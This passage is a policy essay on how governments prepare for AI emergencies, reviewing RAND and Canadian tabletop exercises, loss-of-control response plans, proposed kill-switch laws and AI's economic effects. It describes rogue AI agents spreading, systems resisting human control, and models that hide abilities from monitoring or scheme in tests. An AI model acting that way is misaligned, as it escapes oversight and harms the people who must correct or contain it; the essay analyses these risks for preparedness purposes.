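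Players' first-turn recommendations depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks within days. A president would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so players in every run wanted the government to get better at identifying the source of an attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

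The four groups agreed on a good deal more:

- They all wanted to shut down infected or vulnerable machines, and they all doubted that the government could do it. Private companies own the machines, and foreign manufacturers may have built many of the robots.
- They all wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.
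- They all wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care.
- They all wanted international cooperation, including with China, and saw value in setting up a private channel with Beijing before a crisis.

Two groups also discussed what civilians should do, and their members disagreed. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared they would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks too. That would make it very hard to coordinate a shutdown with companies or call Beijing, and it would affect almost everything else the players recommended.

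Players concluded that the United States "had not done the thinking or built the capabilities" for a response plan. However, RAND's participant figures add up to 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations, who might not know about a plan even if one existed. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. That run is probably the best evidence of what officials would do, but Smith and colleagues mostly report the four runs together.

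### The rest of the "Infinite Potential" series

"Robot Insurgency" is part of RAND's Infinite Potential series. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 700 attendances, though some people may have played more than once.

"Two Moonshots" deals most directly with the arrival of AGI. In the six runs that Predd, Chessen and Smith describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025), players first hear from US intelligence that China will spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because its model has passed a test that the company claims is proof of AGI.

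Players had to judge whether either claim was credible, and wanted the government to be able to check. They disagreed about what to do next. Those most worried about falling behind China favoured speeding up American development or hindering China's, while those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Their views also depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach it would gain a decisive advantage wanted a response so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

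*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject-matter experts. In the "Viral Uplift" scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants' highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases. They were divided on whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to act against the people likely to misuse them.

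RAND has also run a version in which players took the roles of business and civil society leaders. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026), a discussion page about RAND's report, describes it briefly. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises to suggest what such leaders could do when governments are too slow. Frontier developers could set up formal routes for passing warnings up to management, insurers and large customers could demand safety measures, and employers and unions could plan for retraining. These ideas are sensible, but the study combines the exercises with interviews and a literature review, so it is hard to tell what the players contributed.

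### Canada's five futures

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted the scenarios workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants compared several possible futures instead of managing one unfolding crisis.

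Cass-Beggs and da Mota developed the futures in *AI National Security Scenarios* by combining five possible rates of progress up to 2030, two levels of human control over AI, and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). They picked five of the 30 resulting combinations.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly more capable than in 2026, and more reliable | Criminals and terrorists misuse widely available AI |
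| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks but short of AGI | Accidents in critical systems, arms races, and people gradually losing their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War between the powers that control them |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Permanent tyranny by whoever controls it |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Human extinction |

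Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider the superintelligence scenarios the most challenging, and the last one the worst. They think that once an uncontrollable superintelligence could outthink humanity, it would most likely be too late to stop it, so preventing one would be far safer than responding to an emergency. They doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that.

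The report's main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the participants, because the hosts had already set out the scenarios in a background paper sent before the workshop. The hosts deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They also left out any future in which AI reaches human level by 2030 and stays there, since they expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text doesn't necessarily reflect all their views.

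The recommendations are also more ambitious than they first appear. Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" policies from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one scenario, but suggest that governments may need to carry out both as soon as possible. They call the cost "relatively modest" compared with the stakes. However, the bets include stockpiles, citizen defence brigades and new systems for distributing income, which most finance ministries would consider expensive.

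### Exercises with governments in 2026

The most informative exercises of 2026 took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026). Unlike the "Robot Insurgency" participants, these officials were the kind of people who would have to respond to a real crisis.

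In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards. The government's influence over the first company no longer helps much, because attackers can switch to the second model.

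The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem for the cyber agencies, and afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They also lacked a baseline assessment of which essential systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They relied on the model's developer for information about its risks, but thought governments could use public funding and contracts to demand more. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence, which is relevant to the confusion that followed the American warnings about cryptography in December.

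AI had a smaller role in a NATO-Ukraine exercise that FDD (2026), a US think tank, described in June. Ukrainian specialists played attackers who caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure in a fictional country, then used AI-generated social media posts to undermine trust in its government. The exercise was useful practice for an attack in which people use AI as a tool, but the players did not face an AI system acting on its own.

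### What recurred and what the scenarios built in

Some findings came up in exercises with very different scenarios, while others were more or less inevitable because the organisers had written the problem into the scenario.

| Finding | Where it came up | How far the scenario built it in |
|---|---|---|
| Governments need their own ability to assess AI models | "Robot Insurgency", "Two Moonshots", the European exercises | Partly: players always faced a claim or an attack that they couldn't assess |
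| Governments need established ways of working with AI companies | The same three | Partly: companies held information or systems that players needed |
| Officials need plans or thresholds agreed in advance | "Robot Insurgency", the European exercises, Canada | Least: players could have decided that existing plans were good enough |
| Countries need to cooperate, possibly with rivals | "Robot Insurgency", the European exercises, Canada, and some players in "Two Moonshots" | Largely: the threats crossed borders |
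| Essential services need protection or backups | "Robot Insurgency", the European exercises, Canada | Largely: most of the scenarios included attacks on them |
| Officials must identify the attacker quickly | "Robot Insurgency" | Almost entirely: the organisers withheld the answer |
| Disease surveillance is the top priority | "Viral Uplift" | Almost entirely: the crisis was a pandemic |
| It is hard to act against a company that the state has funded | The European exercises | Almost entirely: the organisers made the state its backer |

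The recurring findings are weaker evidence than they might appear from the table, because the exercises were not independent. All of them except Canada's used RAND's format, and several researchers worked on more than one. AISI, which helped run the European exercises, also has a stake in the finding that governments need their own evaluators.

Two of the exercises' findings anticipated problems that later occurred, which is stronger support than more runs of the exercises could provide. CISA reportedly couldn't test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Australian officials depended on OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach in September.

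### How much weight can the findings bear?

There were few players, and RAND did not choose them at random. For "Robot Insurgency", it invited people from agencies that already worked on AI or might be affected by AGI, people who had shown an interest in the subject, and people recommended by invitees and RAND's own experts. Officials who dismiss AGI are less likely to attend a two-hour exercise on it. The funders included philanthropists who support work on AI risk, such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

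The designers' assumptions also limit what players can conclude. Many "Robot Insurgency" players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely, but the designers had decided how far they would spread. The result shows what players would think in that situation and provides no evidence that AI agents could bring it about.

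The exercises also make a less obvious assumption, that the government will know something has happened. In all the role-played crises, the players learn of the problem through an intelligence report, an attack or an outbreak. But in the Medicare case, nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach for almost three months. Ministers working from a briefing can't practise noticing something that nobody has reported.

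There was also no comparison group. Players who faced an ordinary attack by criminals might have asked for the same better attribution, backup systems and response plan, in which case the findings would be about cyberattacks in general and have little to do with AGI. RAND also changed the scenario and the options slightly over the four runs of "Robot Insurgency". Notetakers recorded capabilities that the discussion seemed to imply as well as those that players asked for, so the final list is partly their interpretation.

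RAND could fix some of these problems. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a capability that earlier ones lacked, such as rapid attribution, to see how much it helps. If RAND randomly assigned players to games with and without the capability, and ran each version often enough, the result would be close to an experiment.

Defenders say this criticism mistakes the purpose of exercises, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness". Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) similarly describes the Canadian government's AI scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions. An older example supports the defenders' case. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six exercises from the first half of 1995, in which officials and industry experts faced attacks on information systems during an imagined war with Iran around the year 2000. The war did not happen,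 but governments did have to learn to deal with cyberattacks.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats "Robot Insurgency" as a forecast. It is useful to learn that nobody knows how to shut down a fleet of hijacked delivery robots, whether the hijacker is a rogue AI or a person. But finding gaps is easier than ranking them. Players didn't have to pay for anything they asked for, and each group saw only the gaps that its own scenario exposed. A government with money for one new capability would need another way to choose, such as the scoring that Mengesha and colleagues tried. To justify the word "preparedness", the organisers would also have to show that somebody became better prepared.

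### Has an exercise changed a plan, a budget or a law?

The clearest example of an exercise changing a plan predates the AGI exercises. In June 2024 US agencies, AI developers and cybersecurity companies held their first joint simulation of an attack on an important AI system. Participants said that such an attack would need a different playbook from the usual hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on sharing information about these attacks, which drew on that exercise and a later one. The change was modest, since the playbook is voluntary and covers attacks on AI systems more than attacks by them.

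The AGI exercises have had much less visible effect. RAND's accounts list capabilities that players wanted, but they don't name an agency that went on to build one. The next steps in the "Robot Insurgency" report are more exercises and analysis. Players may have rewritten their departments' plans afterwards, but the public is unlikely to hear about it because governments keep many emergency plans secret.

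Canada's workshop has at least entered the policy debate. The Network for Strategic Analysis's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cites the workshop in support of preparing for advanced AI. It also notes that more than 30 members of Parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority, but doesn't claim that the workshop persuaded them. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight office, led two of the workshop's discussion groups, and the office published its own AI scenarios in February 2026. The workshop may have influenced those scenarios, but writing scenarios was already part of the office's work.

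A ministry could check whether an exercise had been worth the time by giving each gap it exposed to a named official with a deadline, then running the same scenario a year later with different players. If the new players still couldn't say who would order the power company to disconnect, the first exercise had changed very little.

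## What must a government be able to do in an AI emergency?

In exercises, officials kept asking for a response plan. To write one, a government has to list the jobs an AI emergency would require and check who could do each one. Governments already do all of these jobs during cyberattacks, epidemics or floods.

| Job | What existing systems supply | What is missing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Cyber agencies that monitor networks; doctors who must report certain diseases | A view inside developers and cloud companies, and agreed warning signs |
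| Work out who or what caused it | Police and intelligence experience in tracing hackers | A quick way to tell a person using a model from a model acting alone |
| Decide who leads | In the UK, a lead department for each risk and a crisis committee, COBR; in the US, a 2016 directive on cyber incidents | A named lead for an AI system that nobody controls |
| Contain it | Practice in isolating infected computers and people | A clear power to order a shutdown, and a way to find every copy |
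| Keep essential services running | Backup generators and paper procedures in hospitals | Fallbacks for services that depend on one company's model |
| Inform the public | Emergency alerts to mobile phones | Advice agreed beforehand for a threat that specialists may dispute |
| Coordinate abroad | A 24-hour police network for cybercrime; a duty to tell the World Health Organization about dangerous outbreaks | A similar duty for AI incidents |
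| Recover | Backups and official inquiries | A test of whether the threat has gone |

Cyber agencies get the most practice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in its 2025 annual review, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. That is about four a week. An AI emergency might well reach the NCSC first, because it could look like an ordinary hack. Arrests, sanctions and public blame work on people and governments, so responders would need to ask early whether a person was behind the attack.

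Health agencies can learn of a threat earlier than agencies that handle AI emergencies. British doctors must report certain diseases as soon as they suspect them, but California's SB 53 generally requires a developer to report a loss of control only once someone has been hurt.

### What studies of emergency response found

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US federal government would cope with three emergencies: a company loses control of an AI system that is speeding up its own research, a foreign state steals a powerful model, or someone uses an openly released model to develop a biological weapon. In the first case, Wasil, Smith and colleagues wanted the government to halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring AI and security experts together within 48 hours.

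The government was poorly prepared for an AI emergency. Its evaluators could examine models only if companies agreed, and its National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, inspectors based inside the companies, as they are at nuclear plants, a dedicated emergency unit, and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency.

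Some of this has changed since 2024. The study relied partly on reporting duties in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked, and state laws have replaced only some of them. But Trump signed an order in June 2026 that allows the government to assess the most advanced models for national security risks before their release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident*. The hotline looks like an even better idea after OpenAI's warning to Australia sat unread in a public inbox.

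RAND's main study of the subject, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, and outsiders checked little of either.

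*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that the right response depends on whether the AI system is working against the responders. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, the paper recommends an automatic circuit breaker that people can reset quickly, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. If a system is resisting human control, the paper proposes that responders escalate deliberately. They would start by monitoring more closely and isolating particular machines, then disconnect networks and data centres, and cut power to whole regions only to prevent something worse.

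Circuit breakers are cheap enough to install now, and they would be useful even if no AI system ever resisted control. The escalation plan is harder to use because cutting the power would kill people who depend on electrical medical equipment, so officials would need to be very sure what they were facing. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although responders need them to choose between his two approaches.

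Vermeer, also at RAND, examined the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has already spread around the world. He considered shutting down the internet, using specialised AI to hunt the rogue system, and setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electronics. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable and that countries should plan together before a crisis. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, such a loss of control will become a significant risk. But if responders have so few options once a system has spread, it makes sense to prepare mainly for the first hours of an emergency.

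### An unreleased model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a useful test case, in which an unreleased frontier model is running on rented cloud computers outside its developer's control. Suppose an engineer at an American cloud company finds the model on a Saturday night, running on machines in Virginia and near London. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody knows whether a thief put it there.

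#### The first hour

At first only the cloud company knows something is wrong. It can see the machines and the customer's account, but may need the developer's help to identify the model. Neither company has a general duty under US federal law to tell the government, a gap that Representative Ted Lieu wants to close, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report yet either. In the UK, cloud companies must report incidents that substantially disrupt their services, but this one hasn't disrupted anything.

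If somebody calls to report an AI emergency, under the 2016 US directive the FBI would investigate and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, would help the victims. CAISI may know more about the model than either, but it is a testing body, not an emergency service. In the UK, the NCSC would probably take the call and ask AISI for advice.

The government doesn't need a special law to stop these copies, because a cloud company's contract normally lets it suspend a customer who breaks its rules. Before switching the machines off, the company should save their contents for investigators if that doesn't delay containment. Both steps depend on the engineer and whoever is on call.

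#### The first day

By Sunday, officials need to know whether other cloud companies are running copies. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments keep track of computing resources, so responders would at least know whom to call.

US law allows a cloud company to hand over customer records voluntarily if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise investigators will usually need a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the records. Courts can authorise more than searches, and in 2021 one allowed the FBI to delete hackers' malicious code from hundreds of American computers. That operation was part of a criminal investigation, and it is much less clear what a judge could authorise if no person had broken the law.

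The president's emergency economic powers have a similar limit, because they apply only to threats that come largely from abroad. They could cover theft by a foreign state but probably not an accident at an American company. The FBI and the intelligence agencies would lead the response to a theft, while the White House might have to choose an agency to lead the response to an accident. So until officials know what happened, they may not know which agency is in charge or which law it can use.

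British agencies could get a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to obtain information from computers, but it would not give them a general power to switch the computers off. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader and lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting power or communications, and existing law may not be enough. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19. The powers might not cover a model that has done no harm, and even if they did, ministers could not use them to order anyone to switch off the machines in Virginia.

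It is also unclear which British department would lead the response. The technology department's risk register covered loss of control, but Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that this department no longer exists and that the culture department has taken over its cyber security bill. COBR could choose a lead department within hours, but it would be better to decide before an emergency.

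#### The first week

Once the companies have shut down every copy of the model they know of, responders must decide when to lift containment. Gruetzemacher warns that if they lift it before removing the threat, they will have to start over. They can't prove that no copies remain, so they need a standard they can meet, such as clean searches by every large cloud company and no new sightings for a set number of days. They also need to know what the model can do. The developer will have its own test results, but government evaluators should examine the saved copy themselves.

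Other governments will have to search too. The cybercrime police network set up under the Budapest Convention can help preserve evidence quickly, but it doesn't oblige any country to shut a machine down. China isn't a party, so Washington would have to use the separate channel agreed this autumn. Chatham House (2026) expects that only a crisis may produce rapid progress on global AI governance. That is a poor basis for a plan, since Mengesha and colleagues cite the same study as finding that governments built their response networks only during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19.

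The story has probably leaked by now, so ministers should say which services are affected and what people need to do, even if the answer is nothing. They also have to keep those services running. If a cloud company has shut down the machines that hold a hospital's records, the hospital needs another way to get those records. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on where AI systems are deployed, because researchers understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. A government could apply the same idea by listing in advance the essential services that depend on each large model and cloud company.

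### Proposals for new emergency powers

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to restrict, suspend or shut down their models. After certain incidents, the Homeland Security secretary could order them to do so through CISA, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Violating an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

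The bill is poorly suited to the rented-computer case. As Anadolu describes it, the bill covers a company only if it offers the AI system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and an unreleased model earns nothing. Even the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, involved a pre-release model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Orders under the bill also go to the developer, but in the rented-computer case the cloud company controls the machines.

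The British proposals focus more on data centres. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, published by ControlAI as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. These powers would apply to the machines near London. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported the amendment but the government had not endorsed it.

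The House of Lords considered a similar idea in September. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that such powers were necessary but solved only "half the problem", because Britain depends heavily on foreign technology. Civo would gain if customers left foreign cloud providers, but he is right that a British order may not reach those providers.

The bill would let ministers direct regulated companies to take proportionate action against threats to national security, according to a UK Parliament document. That might be enough to stop a British cloud company from running the model, without a special AI power. However, an objection in written evidence published by Parliament was that the bill didn't provide for sharing incident reports with AISI. The bill was still in Parliament in late October.

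The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had proposed wider powers in September 2025. TIME reported that it wanted British officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to a model in an emergency. Restricting access wouldn't help with a model that the public already can't use. The information power would help most in the rented-computer case, because responders could demand records from every cloud company operating in Britain.

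### The civil-liberties objection

Critics of these powers worry about who will hold them and what will count as an emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the American bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion quickly (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety.

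Some of the bill's triggers support his concern about misuse. According to Anadolu, they include an AI system hiding its abilities from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer never intended, even if it has hurt nobody. Models have already schemed in tests, so unless the definitions are narrow, a Homeland Security secretary could probably use these triggers to act against many frontier models, including one from a company the president dislikes. The administration's dispute with Anthropic makes that worry realistic.

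Shutdowns can also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. A single data centre may host newspapers, campaign groups and an opposition party's email, and a minister who closes it would silence them all. Investigations also threaten privacy, because the bill would require companies to preserve operational records, which could include users' private conversations. In Britain, Smith (2026) similarly complains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a clause the government proposed in October would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government has a narrower aim, to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them.

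Supporters can reply that a government without a specific law will still act in an emergency, but by stretching an older law or pressuring companies privately, with fewer safeguards. Some companies seem to agree. NEPIC, an English industry group, reports that American technology companies want a transparent and objective law on kill switches, free of the political pressure that can affect export controls.

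Britain's Civil Contingencies Act shows what safeguards could look like. Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike down regulations that breach human rights. American time limits are weaker. A president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress would normally need a two-thirds vote in both houses to end one, because the president can veto its decision.

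The new proposals contain some safeguards. The American bill would require orders to be proportionate and would give the government no direct control of a company's servers. Computer Weekly reports that Sobel's amendment provides for notice to operators and a challenge in the High Court. These safeguards are sensible, but a court case that takes a month is little help to a business that has been offline for a week. A judge would also need technical evidence from someone other than the minister who gave the order.

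Narrowing the power may be the most useful safeguard. In the rented-computer case, an order to suspend named accounts and search for copies would be enough, so no minister would need to close a whole data centre. A law could allow such an order for 48 hours, require a judge's approval to extend it, and leave anything larger to Parliament or Congress. This would protect most people from an overreaching minister, but it would be too slow for the extreme crises that Gruetzemacher and Vermeer describe, and legislators who want to cover those too would have to accept a more dangerous power.

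### Secure weights, skilled staff and government computers

Some measures take too long to arrange once an emergency has begun, and the most important of these may be protecting model weights. A government has very few ways to get weights back after a thief has copied them, so Wasil and colleagues think preparation for theft should focus mostly on prevention. For the most dangerous systems, they suggest security clearances for key staff, strict limits on who can access the weights, and computers isolated from outside networks.

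These measures would slow research and make it difficult to sell access to a model, so a company with competitors has a reason to put them off. A government could share intelligence about likely thieves, help pay for the security, or make it compulsory. None of this protects models whose weights a company has already published.

Governments also struggle to hire people who understand the models. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration, reports that most federal technical staff can't earn a salary above $195,200. The median software engineer at the AI companies it examines earns more than $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares. No statute authorises CAISI, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose.

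The administration's US Tech Force recruits groups of about 1,000 people to work in federal agencies for one or two years, and it drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Mahmood also proposes a reserve of specialists who keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. He mainly wants it to speed up AI adoption, but it would also suit emergencies, since reservists would know the latest models and could get their security clearances in advance. However, a reservist from OpenAI could be assigned to investigate OpenAI or a competitor, so the reserve would need enough people from different employers to avoid such conflicts of interest.

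Those specialists need secure computers to work on. Mahmood reports that a shortage of secure computing capacity is delaying federal AI projects. In an emergency, the same shortage could prevent evaluators from running a captured model on isolated machines to see what it can do. They would then have to borrow computers from the developer or the cloud company, whose accounts of the incident they were supposed to be checking.

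## How can a government prepare for the economic effects?

A slow loss of office jobs to AI would give a government three problems that an emergency plan doesn't cover. People could lose their jobs or fail to get a first one. Tax revenue could fall, because governments raise much of it from wages. Income and market power could also become concentrated among a few AI companies and their shareholders, many of them abroad.

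The three problems may not arrive together. For example, if a firm stops hiring graduates but lays nobody off, there are no new claims from laid-off staff, but the tax office still loses the income tax those graduates would have paid.

### Has AI started to affect jobs?

The best-known American evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 per cent since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed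 group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms or controlled for remote work and interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, part of the trend predated widespread use of generative AI, and the gap was larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

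Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work is responsible. The New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

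These findings conflict less than they seem to because the New York Fed was explaining unemployment among graduates, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations, including customer service. Remote work could have started the decline in junior hiring, and AI could have deepened it later.

Low adoption is also evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. Employ America, a research group, cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 3.7 per cent of US firms reported using AI in September 2023. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the bureau changed its question in November 2025, so a jump between surveys before and after that month could come partly from the new wording.

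### What happens to tax revenue when wages shrink?

Many governments tax wages more heavily than profits and investment income. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of a country's output and owners of capital receive the rest. The government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent.

revenue = output × (labour share × 30% + capital share × 15%)

| Labour share | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Revenue | Output growth needed to restore revenue to 24 |
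|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 6 | 24 | None |
| 50% | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 6.7% |
| 30% | 9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 23% |
| 0% | 0 | 15 | 15 | 60% |

When the labour share falls to 50 per cent, the government loses 1.5. If spending on unemployment benefits also rises by 1.5, output has to grow by 13.3 per cent to cover both.

Very fast growth would solve the revenue problem even if wages disappeared. If output reached 200 and there was no labour income, the government would collect 30, more than it started with, though it would have far more people to support. Finance ministries should worry more about a middle case, in which AI replaces many workers but adds little to output.

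The government could also raise its tax on capital. At a labour share of 50 per cent, raising the rate from 15 to 18 per cent would bring revenue back to 24 if companies didn't respond by investing less or moving abroad, but they might. Reason (2026) cites research from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, that associates higher corporate taxes with less spending on research and fewer patents.

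A country without its own AI industry has a harder problem. If half the capital income went to foreign companies and the government couldn't tax it, revenue in the second row would be only 18.75, and output would have to grow by 28 per cent. This resembles the Transformation Economy in the British government's scenarios, where most AI profits go abroad.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Both companies recommend policies that would affect them. OpenAI's paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", published in April 2026, includes ideas such as shifting taxes towards capital, creating a national investment fund for all citizens and separating health and retirement benefits from a particular employer (OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*). The paper suggests higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps taxes "related to automated labor" (quoted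 by CFO Dive). It warns that a shift away from wages could erode the payroll taxes that fund programmes such as Social Security, the US public pension system (InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*).

OpenAI's web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas in its paper "intentionally early and exploratory". The company's more immediate requests are milder. Its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) supports worker training, regional AI hubs and more data on how AI is changing work, and leaves tax changes and wealth funds to a "more ambitious" agenda that the company promises to develop with policymakers.

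Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the US unemployment rate, which was 4.3 per cent when the company published them in June, according to Fortune (2026).

- **At about 5 per cent,** the government would give more Americans investment accounts, starting with young adults and workers in exposed occupations. It would also offer wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse one.
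- **At about 10 per cent,** it would lengthen unemployment benefits and pay for basic needs once they ran out. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, provided that they applied to every company.
- **Above any previous peak,** it might need a basic income, a wealth fund and new taxes on AI use or capital gains. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for this case.

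Anthropic is unusually open about the weak evidence for some of its ideas. Wage insurance did well in an American study, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining also has a mixed record, though short programmes tied to specific employers have raised participants' incomes.

The accounts are the least useful of Anthropic's measures in a sudden crisis, because investments take years to grow. A worker who receives $1,000 this year and loses her job in 2028 will have very little in her account. Anthropic acknowledges this and puts the accounts first so that the investments have more time to grow.

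### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund invests on behalf of citizens and spends the returns on public services or pays them out. According to The Fulcrum, Norway's fund, built on oil revenue, holds $2.1 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Texas and New Mexico have also had funds for decades.

Proposals for AI funds differ widely in size. Sam Altman has suggested that OpenAI and other leading developers each give 5 per cent of their shares to such a fund, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half of the biggest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). The government would also get voting shares and enough board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens, according to *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Sanders's office.

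Suppose OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year. A 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion and pay $2 billion a year, or about $6 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A 50 per cent stake would pay about $60 per person. Stakes in other companies would add to this, but the fund would replace a lost salary only if AI companies became many times more valuable.

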